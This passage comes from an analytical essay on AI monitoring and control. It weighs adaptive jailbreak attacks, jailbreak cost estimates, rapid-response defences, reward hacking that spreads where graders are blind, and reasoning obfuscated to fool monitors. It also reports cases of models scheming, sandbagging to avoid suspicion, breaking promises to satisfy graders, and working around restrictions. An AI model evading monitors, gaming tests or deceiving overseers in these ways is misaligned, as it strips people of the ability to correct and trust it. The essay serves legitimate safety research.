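| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Markers | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Every defence did worse in the adaptive test than in the fixed one. The fixed test could also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. On Llama, the reminder and the markers did almost equally well in the fixed test, but the adaptive attacker succeeded nearly twice as often against the markers.

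The attacker gained little from reading the replies, however. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen with 100 of the requests, hiding the replies and telling the attacker only that each attempt had failed. It succeeded on 41 requests against the layered defence, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the fixed test. Without a defence, the figures were 70, 72 and 33. Repetition alone could account for a rise of this size. If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 64% of the time, more than the 45% in the table.

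Most of what looks like adaptation in this experiment was persistence, so hiding the reason for a flag does little to help the company stop someone who keeps trying. Limiting the number of attempts, for example by suspending an account after several flagged requests, might help more. However, a stronger attacker than the small model used here could well learn more from the replies, and ten attempts is a low limit for a serious attacker.

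The layered defence also refused more harmless requests. On 250 safe prompts written to look harmful, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% with Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% with Llama. Changing the prompt caused most of the wrongful refusals, while checking the answer provided most of the extra protection. A developer might keep the answer check and drop some of the prompt changes to refuse fewer harmless requests.

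An earlier version of the defence tried to spare harmless users by protecting only the prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Any two-stage monitor, including the cascade in the newer Constitutional Classifiers, has this weakness to some degree, because the second stage can't correct the first stage's misses.

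### What a jailbreak costs to find

A defence that eventually fails can still make attacks harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this difficulty in hours of expert work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer forbidden questions about biology, using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. But its experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

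This pair shows what developers can achieve in one of the areas they defend most heavily. AISI found much less progress on other kinds of harmful request, and some recent systems were still vulnerable to simple jailbreaks that anyone could find. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to jailbreak; differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the rest to how much effort developers put into their safeguards.

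In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing leading AI companies' safeguards, Davies emphasises that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate the work. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures the cost of jailbreaking AI models in dollars. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models and estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 for every subject tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone.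 For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI warns that this doesn't certify the two strongest models as secure, because the figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert who built on what worked found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A price above $14,000 would still discourage petty thieves, but it would be a minor expense for an organisation trying to build a weapon.

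The benefit of making a system harder to attack also depends on whether the attacker can use another one instead. Someone who wants instructions for a cyberattack can switch from a well-defended model to Grok, much as American card fraudsters could move from shops to websites. The public's protection then depends largely on the capable model that is easiest to jailbreak. Someone who wants one particular customer's database has to get past the company's own monitor, so the company gets the full benefit of making that monitor harder to beat.

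These figures are for finding a jailbreak, which many people can then share. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the search took about 25 seconds per user. If the developer blocks it after ten people have used it, that rises to 42 minutes. A developer can therefore increase the effort per user by blocking jailbreaks sooner, even if they are as easy to find as before.

### Responding after the first success

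Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, propose a defence in which the developer accepts that some new jailbreaks will work, looks for them in the traffic, and quickly blocks others like them. The method assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer afterwards, even if not in time to stop it.

The main difficulty is that the developer may have only one example of a jailbreak to learn from. Peng and colleagues have a language model write many imitations of it, each aimed at a different harmful request. They then train a classifier on the imitations and ordinary harmless queries, and set its threshold so that it refuses about as many queries as before.

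The researchers tested this on three models with six known kinds of jailbreak, generating 1,000 imitations of each kind. After the classifier had learned from one example of each, attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often. Altered versions, which stand in for attackers' attempts to get around the new defence, succeeded 93.6% less often. Without the imitations, about 12% of all the test attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000 per kind. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly.

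Another method had a language model write text patterns that matched the known jailbreaks. It did nearly as well on attacks of the same kind but much worse on the altered versions. SpamAssassin's rules had the same weakness.

Rapid response falls between the two assumptions about oversight. It is designed for adversaries who will find ways past the current monitor, but, like a design for drift, it relies on the next attacks resembling recent ones closely enough to learn from. That is reasonable when many people copy a jailbreak and make small changes to it. The researchers prepared the altered jailbreaks in advance, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when attackers respond to the defence. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew how the method worked might be able to design new jailbreaks to exploit it.

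The method also depends on noticing the first success. Suppose a new jailbreak gets past the company's monitor, and reviewers audit 1,000 of the million daily sessions at random. If people use the jailbreak 1,000 times a day, the reviewers will find it about once a day. If one careful person uses it ten times a day, they will find it about once every 100 days. So rapid response works best against jailbreaks that spread and offers little protection against someone who keeps one private. Developers can improve their chances by paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, if honest testers find the same ones that criminals do.

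Even a fast response comes too late if the first successful jailbreak does serious damage. Peng and colleagues consider the method better suited to harms that build up over many exchanges. If a thief needs 106 sessions to copy a database, the company may be able to block the jailbreak before the theft is complete. It could not respond in time if a jailbreak made an agent delete the database in one step.

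Evidence from real deployments is still limited. AISI names faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks as one reason some systems became harder to break, but those systems also gained better safety training and real-time monitoring over the same period, and AISI doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Developers can't rely on finding and repairing jailbreaks when anyone can download a model's weights, because they can't repair copies already running on other people's computers.

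## Do AI systems themselves fail like adversaries or like noise?

In some of the company's 100 harmful sessions a day, the agent itself may cause the harm while doing something ordinary for a well-meaning customer. It might empty the wrong folder because it misread a name, or switch off a backup that was slowing its work and leave this out of its report. The company can learn a lot from samples of past sessions about how often agents misread names, but much less about an agent that hides what it has done.

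### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of AI models' error is systematic. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. A model that always pursued the same wrong goal would have high bias, and one that made a different mistake each time would have high variance. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

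Suppose an agent writes code that passes a test in a share p of its attempts, with a pass scored 1 and a failure 0. The average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² comes from bias and p(1 − p) from variance, so the error-incoherence, or the share of error due to variance, is p. An agent that passes nine times in ten has an error of 0.1 and an error-incoherence of 90%, while one that always fails has an error of 1 and an error-incoherence of zero.

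The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered science and general-knowledge questions, repaired software, and answered questions designed to reveal dangerous attitudes. On all these tasks, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as inconsistent or slightly more so. In an artificial task, the researchers trained small networks to imitate each step of a procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

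Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a hidden goal. In their summary, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for badly specified training goals, which could produce consistent errors even in a very capable model.

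The company can reduce inconsistent errors by asking for several attempts before the agent does anything irreversible. If an agent picks the wrong folder in 10% of attempts, independently each time, a majority of three attempts will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if it has consistently misunderstood which folder the customer means, all three attempts will repeat the mistake and the vote won't correct it. In the study, averaging more answers likewise steadily reduced variance but left bias unchanged.

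### What the critics got right

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the share of a model's error due to variance doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely "incoherent", yet it hardly ever errs. The criticism is correct, and it matters for oversight because consistent errors can grow even as their share of the total shrinks. If an agent's error rises from 0.10 on short tasks to 0.40 on long ones, while the part due to bias falls from a half to a quarter, the error due to bias doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

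One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. In their revised summary, the researchers call the relationship with model size "inconsistent". This largely addresses another criticism in the essay, that the original had emphasised the results where larger models did worse.

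Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain why their mistakes become more erratic with longer reasoning. To test this, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but noticeably less consistent, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the trend. Another possible explanation is that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly end in more different answers than a short one, which may be due to the questions and have little to do with the models. The correlation is enough reason for the company to expect more erratic mistakes in long sessions. It is a weaker basis for predicting how future models will fail, since a better model may need less reasoning for the same task.

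Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that systems which steadily optimise one fixed goal are vanishingly rare among all possible systems. The critical essay argues that systems which write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them anyway. The essay's reply seems right, given how hard developers work to build agents that can stick to a task for days.

The essay's most important objection for oversight is that the study assumes away models that deceive. Its benchmark tasks have known right answers and give a model little reason to act differently when unmonitored. Hägele and colleagues accept that their method reveals little about hidden goals. It could even count deliberate harm as noise. Suppose an agent copies customer data whenever it sees no sign of a monitor, which happens in one session out of 100. Scored like the coding test, it has an error-incoherence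 of 99%, the same as an agent that carelessly leaks data at the same rate. The study is good evidence about the ordinary mistakes of 2025 models, but almost no evidence about whether a model would deceive its overseers.

### Watching agents at work

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. One of its most capable models reviews each session, including the agent's written reasoning, and passes worrying cases to people. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

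If the total was 20 million, there was one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions, half the base rate in the company's example. With no top-level case in 20 million sessions, the true rate would probably be below about one in seven million, provided the monitor detects every case. If it detects only half of them, that upper limit doubles. If schemers are the agents that can evade the monitor, the absence of alerts sets no upper limit on the rate.

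One reader raised this problem when OpenAI published the results. The monitor had caught everything that employees reported on their own, but the reader considered this an easy test and asked how the monitor would do against attacks designed to evade it. A researcher who works on the system replied that the model would first have to come up with such an attack, and that the monitor should detect the planning because current models reason in readable text and seem to have little control over it. The researcher also said that testing the monitor against deliberate evasion was a high priority.

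This is a reasonable answer as long as the reasoning stays readable and complete. It is also an argument about this generation of models, and new evidence appeared within months. In July, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that an internal model built for very long tasks had worked around restrictions in ways earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, rebuilt its monitoring to judge whole sessions instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

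That model was an adaptive adversary, because when a safeguard blocked one route, it tried another. Persistence at its task was enough to cause this, without any ill will towards the safeguard. Some of its other failures looked more like noise. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and that training them to remember helped them stay within the rules. The same agent can therefore need both kinds of monitor within a few hours.

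### Errors that gather where the check is blind

Training can also make an agent's errors depend on a monitor. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the grader has a blind spot, training rewards the errors it misses.

Suppose that at the start a model makes an honest attempt 90% of the time, cheats in a way the grader catches 9% of the time, and cheats in a way it misses 1% of the time. Honest attempts succeed half the time, cheats that the grader catches earn nothing, and hidden cheats always earn full marks. If each behaviour spreads in proportion to its reward, the mixture changes like this:

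| Rounds of training | Honest attempts | Cheats the grader catches | Cheats the grader misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 97.8% | 0% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| 7 | 41.3% | 0% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 8.1% | 0% | 91.9% |

The grader caught nine in ten cheats before training and none afterwards. The average score rose from 46% to 96%, so the model would appear to the developer to have become much better at its job and stopped cheating.

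The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the size of each step. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's share is

Cov(w, s)/w̄,

where w is the reward for an attempt, w̄ is the average reward, and s is 1 if the attempt has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. For hidden cheats in the first round, this is (0.01 − 0.46 × 0.01)/0.46, or about 1.2 percentage points, which takes them from 1% to 2.2%.

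*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on small language models. Rewards depended on a hidden quality of each action, and some actions were given an arbitrary trait correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that no action had at the start couldn't spread. So a blind spot does no harm until a model happens to produce behavior that falls in it, which is more likely in long training runs with a lot of trial and error.

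*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes an earlier version of this at OpenAI, with a real monitor. During training, an advanced model discovered two ways to pass coding tests without doing the work, and both spread to nearly every task. The monitor, a weaker model, caught 60% of these cheats when it read only the advanced model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read its reasoning.

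Baker and colleagues then tried penalising a model whenever the monitor found bad intentions in its reasoning. They used a less advanced model, on tasks where it could cheat by changing the tests. The penalty worked at first, producing a more capable agent that cheated no more than one trained without it. With more training, however, the agent learned to write reasoning that looked innocent to the monitor, and it still cheated at a significant rate.

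Baker and colleagues recommend not training hard against a model's reasoning, even if this makes the model slightly worse. They also raise the possibility that a developer who repairs only the flaws a monitor finds might slowly push a model towards flaws the monitor misses. They had no evidence of this, but the company should keep it in mind if it corrects its agents whenever its monitor flags them. It also affects OpenAI's answer about evasion, because the reasoning will stay readable only if developers resist training it to look good.

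### Working out what the grader rewards

Besides learning to exploit a single blind spot it stumbles on, a model could learn the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this habit reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

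The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which graders reward one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in how often the two copies showed the behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

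They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had described graders that reward finishing the task and leaders who prefer honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on.

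The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents as after it had read the ones about task completion, so those documents didn't turn an honest model into a dishonest one. The belief that graders reward honesty did change its behaviour, so its good behaviour in that case depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

Training a model to cheat on tests also made it more of a reward-seeker in general. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the gap on a coding-style question unrelated to cheating rose from 33 points to 86.

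Once an agent is in use, a monitor can take the place of the grader. A reward-seeking agent isn't hostile to the company's monitor, and would behave well wherever it expected the monitor to look and to disapprove of misbehaviour. Good results in monitored sessions would therefore be little evidence of how the agent behaves in unmonitored ones.

It isn't clear how common this is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers. Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied than o3's, but one failed replication can't show that this was the reason.

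The simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* gives a reason to think the variety of training tasks matters. Suppose training includes 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own trick. Each trick earns reward in only one kind of task, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards earns it in all 1,000. This general habit can therefore prevail over the tricks even if it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more varied the training must be.

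Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, turns such arguments into a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper makes the same prediction about varied training when the amount of computing is fixed. This is a problem for developers, because varied training is also a standard way to stop a model from learning narrow tricks. The framework could be very useful for oversight, since it might let a developer spot a growing trait during training, before anyone has to catch it in a live session.

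### Telling deception from confusion

By September 2025, controlled tests had found behaviour consistent with scheming in several leading models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. More recent reports come from developers' own safety documents. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 document in which Anthropic describes a Claude Mythos model that gained access to answers it wasn't authorised to see, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

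That case is hard to explain as noise, since the model chose its answer with a possible inspection in mind. But it is a single episode, and many other reports are more ambiguous. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 research, mentions that Anthropic detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. A model can be aware of a grader and still answer honestly, as a student can in an exam.

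*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) proposes a way to define the difference. In its example, two AI gardeners work for owners who want natural-looking gardens full of native plants. One has come to think of beauty as symmetry, so it plants imported tulips in perfect hexagons and proudly explains why. The other understands what its owner wants but prefers a field of grass that needs little attention, so it puts in native flowers before each visit and lets the grass take over afterwards.

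Write A for an agent's real goal, B for its behaviour and O for whether anyone is observing it. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For the confused gardener,

I(B; O | A) ≈ 0,

which means that, given its goal, its behaviour is the same whether or not the owner is there. For the deceptive gardener, this quantity is well above zero. The confused gardener's problem lies elsewhere, in the low mutual information between the goal its owner intended and the goal it has.

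The definition is clear, but the company can't use it directly, because nobody can read A from the outside and the company can judge only from the sessions it observes. Young, who gives no experimental results, admits that limited observation may make it impossible to tell which problem an agent has, and suggests making inspections unpredictable.

The company can vary whether an agent believes that anyone is watching. Suppose the agents themselves cause all 100 harmful sessions a day. The company could tell agents in a random half of sessions that monitoring is on and agents in the other half that it is off, while recording everything. If the agents are merely confused, each half should contain about 50 harmful sessions, and chance would rarely make the two counts differ by more than 20. A split of 80 and 20 would be strong evidence that the agents' behaviour depends on whether they believe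 they are being watched.

This has the same logic as Gower-Winter's experiment with swapped labels, and a similar weakness, because the company must be able to find the harmful sessions in both halves. The agents must also believe what the company tells them. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a test of reward-seeking and choose the answer they expect the testers to prefer, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that an agent had a secret plan, since a notice about monitoring may just remind it to be careful. But the company could stop assuming that monitored sessions are a fair sample of the rest.

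### Can drift turn into deception?

Deception could also arise from changes that nobody chose. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, examines the hypothesis that an aligned system will become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for good behaviour with fixed, imperfect tests. The modifications might come from further training or from an agent's own long-term memory. Harmful changes that the tests miss would survive and build up, just as faulty agents that the monitor misses remain when the company retires those it flags.

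To see how fast this might happen, they simulated 10,000 agents. Each agent has its own chance per step of becoming misaligned, and its misalignment is either detectable or not. At every step, the developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with aligned ones that inherit traits from the current population.

Alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the population lost about as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 10 and 20. This happens because the developers tend to catch fast-drifting agents early, and so unintentionally select for stability as well. When very stable agents were rarer at the start, much more hidden misalignment built up before the decline slowed.

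Another simulation by Clymer and colleagues is closer to what Baker and colleagues saw. When a detector raises an alarm during training, the model can reduce the penalty by becoming better aligned or by making the detector less accurate. Training does a little of both, so each correction slightly weakens the detector. However, fooling the detector might damage abilities the model needs for its work, in which case training would push against fooling it.

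Clymer and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. They reason that random changes tend to destroy alignment because it is a very specific state. But hidden misalignment is also very specific, because the agent has to be misaligned and still pass every test. Drift would favour hidden misalignment only if there were far more ways to be secretly misaligned than aligned, if small changes could lead from one to the other without hurting performance, and if training tended to produce whichever kind of state was more numerous. They knew of no tests of these claims.

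Clymer and colleagues collected mixed evidence on the hypothesis. Some studies found that agents' goals shift during long tasks, or that further training on harmless data can undo safety training. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning appears mostly benign even though its developers didn't train it to be harmless or honest. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language models, though it may describe more capable ones better.

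The company could look for this kind of selection by keeping one check out of its decisions about which agents to correct or retire. It might base those decisions on its ordinary monitor and have reviewers apply a different check to a sample of the agents that pass. If the second check finds more harm each month while the monitor finds less, misbehaviour is probably moving to where the monitor can't detect it. The company would then be tempted to retire agents based on the second check too, but if it did, it would need a third check to look for the same selection.

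## When is each assumption warranted?

Every extra check takes money and staff from other work, so the company has to decide which threats justify one. People recommend assuming the worst for several reasons, most of which would hold even if no adversary existed.

### Reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, separated the reasons for assuming the worst case in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) after noticing that he had confused two of them. One reason is that something is optimising against you. Suppose one wording in a million gets a harmful request past the monitor. If the people behind the company's 100 harmful sessions a day choose their words without regard to the monitor, one session gets through about every 27 years. Someone who searches for that wording may find it within a week and then use it every day. The rarity of disastrous actions is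 therefore not reassuring when someone may be looking for them. Anyone who doubts the worst-case assumption has to show that nobody is searching, or that the weak points are too hard to find. An experiment like Gower-Winter's could show whether anyone is reacting to the monitor, and the hours a red team spends trying to beat it give some idea of how hard that is.

Another reason is that most possible outcomes are bad, so even an aimless process will probably produce a bad one. Some researchers argue that training is more likely to produce a deceptive model than a well-intentioned one because there are more ways to be deceptive. Shlegeris points out that training has no intent to harm, so the risk depends on how common harmful models are, not on whether they exist. Suppose 10 of the 100 agent versions that pass the company's tests are harmful, and the company picks one version at random. A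 new test that removes five of the harmful ones cuts the risk from 10% to about 5%. But if an opponent knows ten ways past the monitor and the company blocks five, the opponent uses one of the other five. Evidence about the share of harmful versions would settle the argument about training, though a harmful version that the company picks by chance may then act as an adversary.

Cryptographers assume the worst case, designing codes as if an eavesdropper read every message. They know that usually nobody does, but a code that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. The assumption is harder to justify when it makes the problem unsolvable or makes the solution require too many resources, as happens when a monitor trying to learn an exact cut-off faces the halving attack.

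Preparing for bad scenarios can also make sense when effort makes the most difference there. Suppose the chance of success is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the progress made minus the difficulty of the problem. A little more progress then raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a project with odds of a million to one against it. Advice that makes its odds five times better leaves them at 200,000 to one, which is still hopeless. The same advice would take a project from a 15% chance of success to 47%. By this reasoning, optimists should work on scenarios worse than they expect, but pessimists should work on better ones. Applying it requires evidence about how hard the problem is and perhaps about how many people are already working on each scenario.

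Finally, many small risks can add up. Shlegeris thinks it unlikely that a terrorist will join the team that labels an AI's training data, but guesses that there are 100 equally plausible ways for things to go wrong. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of happening in a year, the chance of at least one is 9.5%. The way to dispute this is to estimate the individual risks and check whether they are really independent. (Shlegeris also credits a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, with the more general point that people's plans are usually too optimistic.)

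Only the argument about being optimised against includes the claim that an adversary exists. The others may justify bigger samples, extra backups or stricter limits on what agents can do, but they give the company little reason to hide its monitor's scores or randomise the monitor's thresholds, because accidents don't exploit a predictable monitor. Someone who wants a general solution may still design for an adversary, but has to show that the design is worth the resources it takes and can't claim that an attack is likely.

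### The security mindset

Yudkowsky makes a well-known case for treating AI safety like computer security in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The term "security mindset" comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Schneier recalled a toy ant farm that came with a card to send off for live ants. A friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address a customer wrote down.

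Yudkowsky's essay is a dialogue in which a security professional describes a program that takes one-kilobyte inputs. About 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs are possible, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. Someone trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an adversary who understands the program might find one. The professional adds that the optimisation matters more than the adversary. Anything that selects for strange behaviour will tend to find it, including training that rewards whatever a grader misses.

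The dialogue distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time. A paranoid programmer who worries that someone will steal a password file encrypts it, then hides the key, then perhaps encrypts the key too. A better programmer stores only a scrambled version that can be used to check passwords but can't be turned back into them. The system then no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

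For the company, ordinary paranoia would mean adding a second monitor for disguised requests and a third for requests split into pieces. The security mindset would mean asking why an agent that books travel can open the customer database. Removing that access stops both thieves and confused agents, so the company doesn't have to work out which it is facing. Yudkowsky similarly recommends that advanced AI use only the abilities an operator has approved, so that safety doesn't depend on an operator reacting in time.

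Such designs take longer to build and leave out features. In Yudkowsky's second dialogue, the same professional, a fictional character, guesses that building a new kind of system securely takes at least 50% longer or two more years, whichever is less. The professional concedes that fixing bugs as they appear is a reasonable plan for a product that isn't connected to the internet, has few users, handles no money or valuable data, and can't injure anyone. The company's agents don't meet most of those conditions, but an internal tool that suggests meeting titles might meet them all.

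### Asking for a real attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that much research on attacks no longer reflected real attackers. More than fifty papers on defending image classifiers had used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. The researchers looked for a real product that someone would want to attack and that would require the change to be invisible, but couldn't find a convincing example.

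A common example of an adversarial attack was a stop sign with tiny changes that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows signs down. A classifier that resisted invisible changes but misread more ordinary signs might make a car less safe.

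Gilmer and colleagues accepted that attackers exist. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright detectors, and their viewers tolerate the lower quality. Spammers and malware writers have been evading classifiers for years. The researchers asked anyone defending a system for security reasons to give at least one plausible example of an attacker and a full threat model, including who moves first and whether the game repeats. If the attacker moves first and ignores the monitor, the attacks come from a fixed distribution, and the defender can learn from samples of them.

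Critics have made similar points about software that detects intruders on computer networks. Many laboratory attacks use gradients, calculations that show which small change to an input would most mislead a model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes a slogan from a study by Apruzzese and colleagues: "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites another study by the same group, which found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. Defences against such attacks tend to take a lot of resources and bring little benefit.

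*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had presented as real-world cases, mainly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to attack it. For these and the other cases, the paper suggests cheaper ways to reduce the risk than making the model robust.

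Defending against unlikely opponents also leaves less time for common failures. Suppose 95 of the company's 100 harmful sessions a day are accidents and five are attacks. With a month of work, its engineers could either halve the accidents or stop all the attacks. Halving the accidents would prevent 47.5 sessions a day, so stopping the attacks is the better choice only if an attack does more than 9.5 times as much harm as an accident.

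### What the critics leave open

The slogan about gradients describes attackers' methods, so it helps a defender choose which attacks to prepare for, but it doesn't show that attacks are rare. Spammers got past filters by rewording emails, and many jailbreaks in the 2023 collection came from ordinary forums. These examples support Gilmer and colleagues' demand for realistic threat models, but they don't justify a company ignoring attackers.

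The absence of past attacks is also weak evidence about the future. In Tan and colleagues' study, an online payment company's loss rate doubled in the month when fraudsters discovered its detector's flaws. Attacks that once required an expert can become easier, as automated jailbreaking has shown. Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers should consider hypothetical future threats, as long as they give more weight to real ones. Waiting for the first attack is a poor plan for systems that are hard to change later, and Yudkowsky argues that nobody can simply add robustness to a finished product.

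The two sides also agree more than they seem to. Gilmer and colleagues describe attacks on classifiers as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once someone makes it a target. A developer who trains an agent against a monitor makes that monitor a target, even if no outsider attacks it. A developer asked to name its attacker can therefore reasonably name its own training process, provided that the monitor's verdicts affect training.

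### A break-even rule

What remains is largely a question of money. Let π now be the probability that an adversary is at work on a given day (earlier it stood for the base rate). If so, the adversary does damage D under the ordinary design. A robust design would avert L of that damage, but costs an extra C every day whether or not anyone attacks. The average daily loss is πD with the ordinary design and C + π(D − L) with the robust one. The robust design is therefore better when

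πL > C, or π > C/L.

Suppose the robust design causes 3,000 extra false alarms a day, each costing $5 of a reviewer's time, and would avert a $10 million loss from an attack. C is then $15,000, and the design breaks even if the probability of an attack is 15,000/10,000,000, or 0.15% a day. That is about one attack every 22 months, or a 42% chance of at least one in a year. For a company that expects one serious attempt in ten years, the design would cost more than it saves.

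The result depends heavily on the cost of a false alarm. If the monitor blocks customers and each wrongful block costs $30, the break-even chance of an attack rises to 0.9% a day, or one attack every 16 weeks. If a better design adds only 500 false alarms at $5 each, it falls to 0.025% a day, or one attack every 11 years. Reducing false alarms may therefore do more to settle which assumption to use than debating how likely an attack is.

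Two common mistakes make a robust design look better than it is. One is to use the whole $10 million for L when the design would stop only half of such attacks. Counting only that half cuts L to $5 million and doubles the break-even. The other is to leave out ordinary harm that the design misses. When nobody is evading either monitor, the file-log monitor misses 20 more harmful sessions a day than its rival. At $1,000 each, these would add $20,000 to C and raise the break-even from 0.15% to 0.35%.

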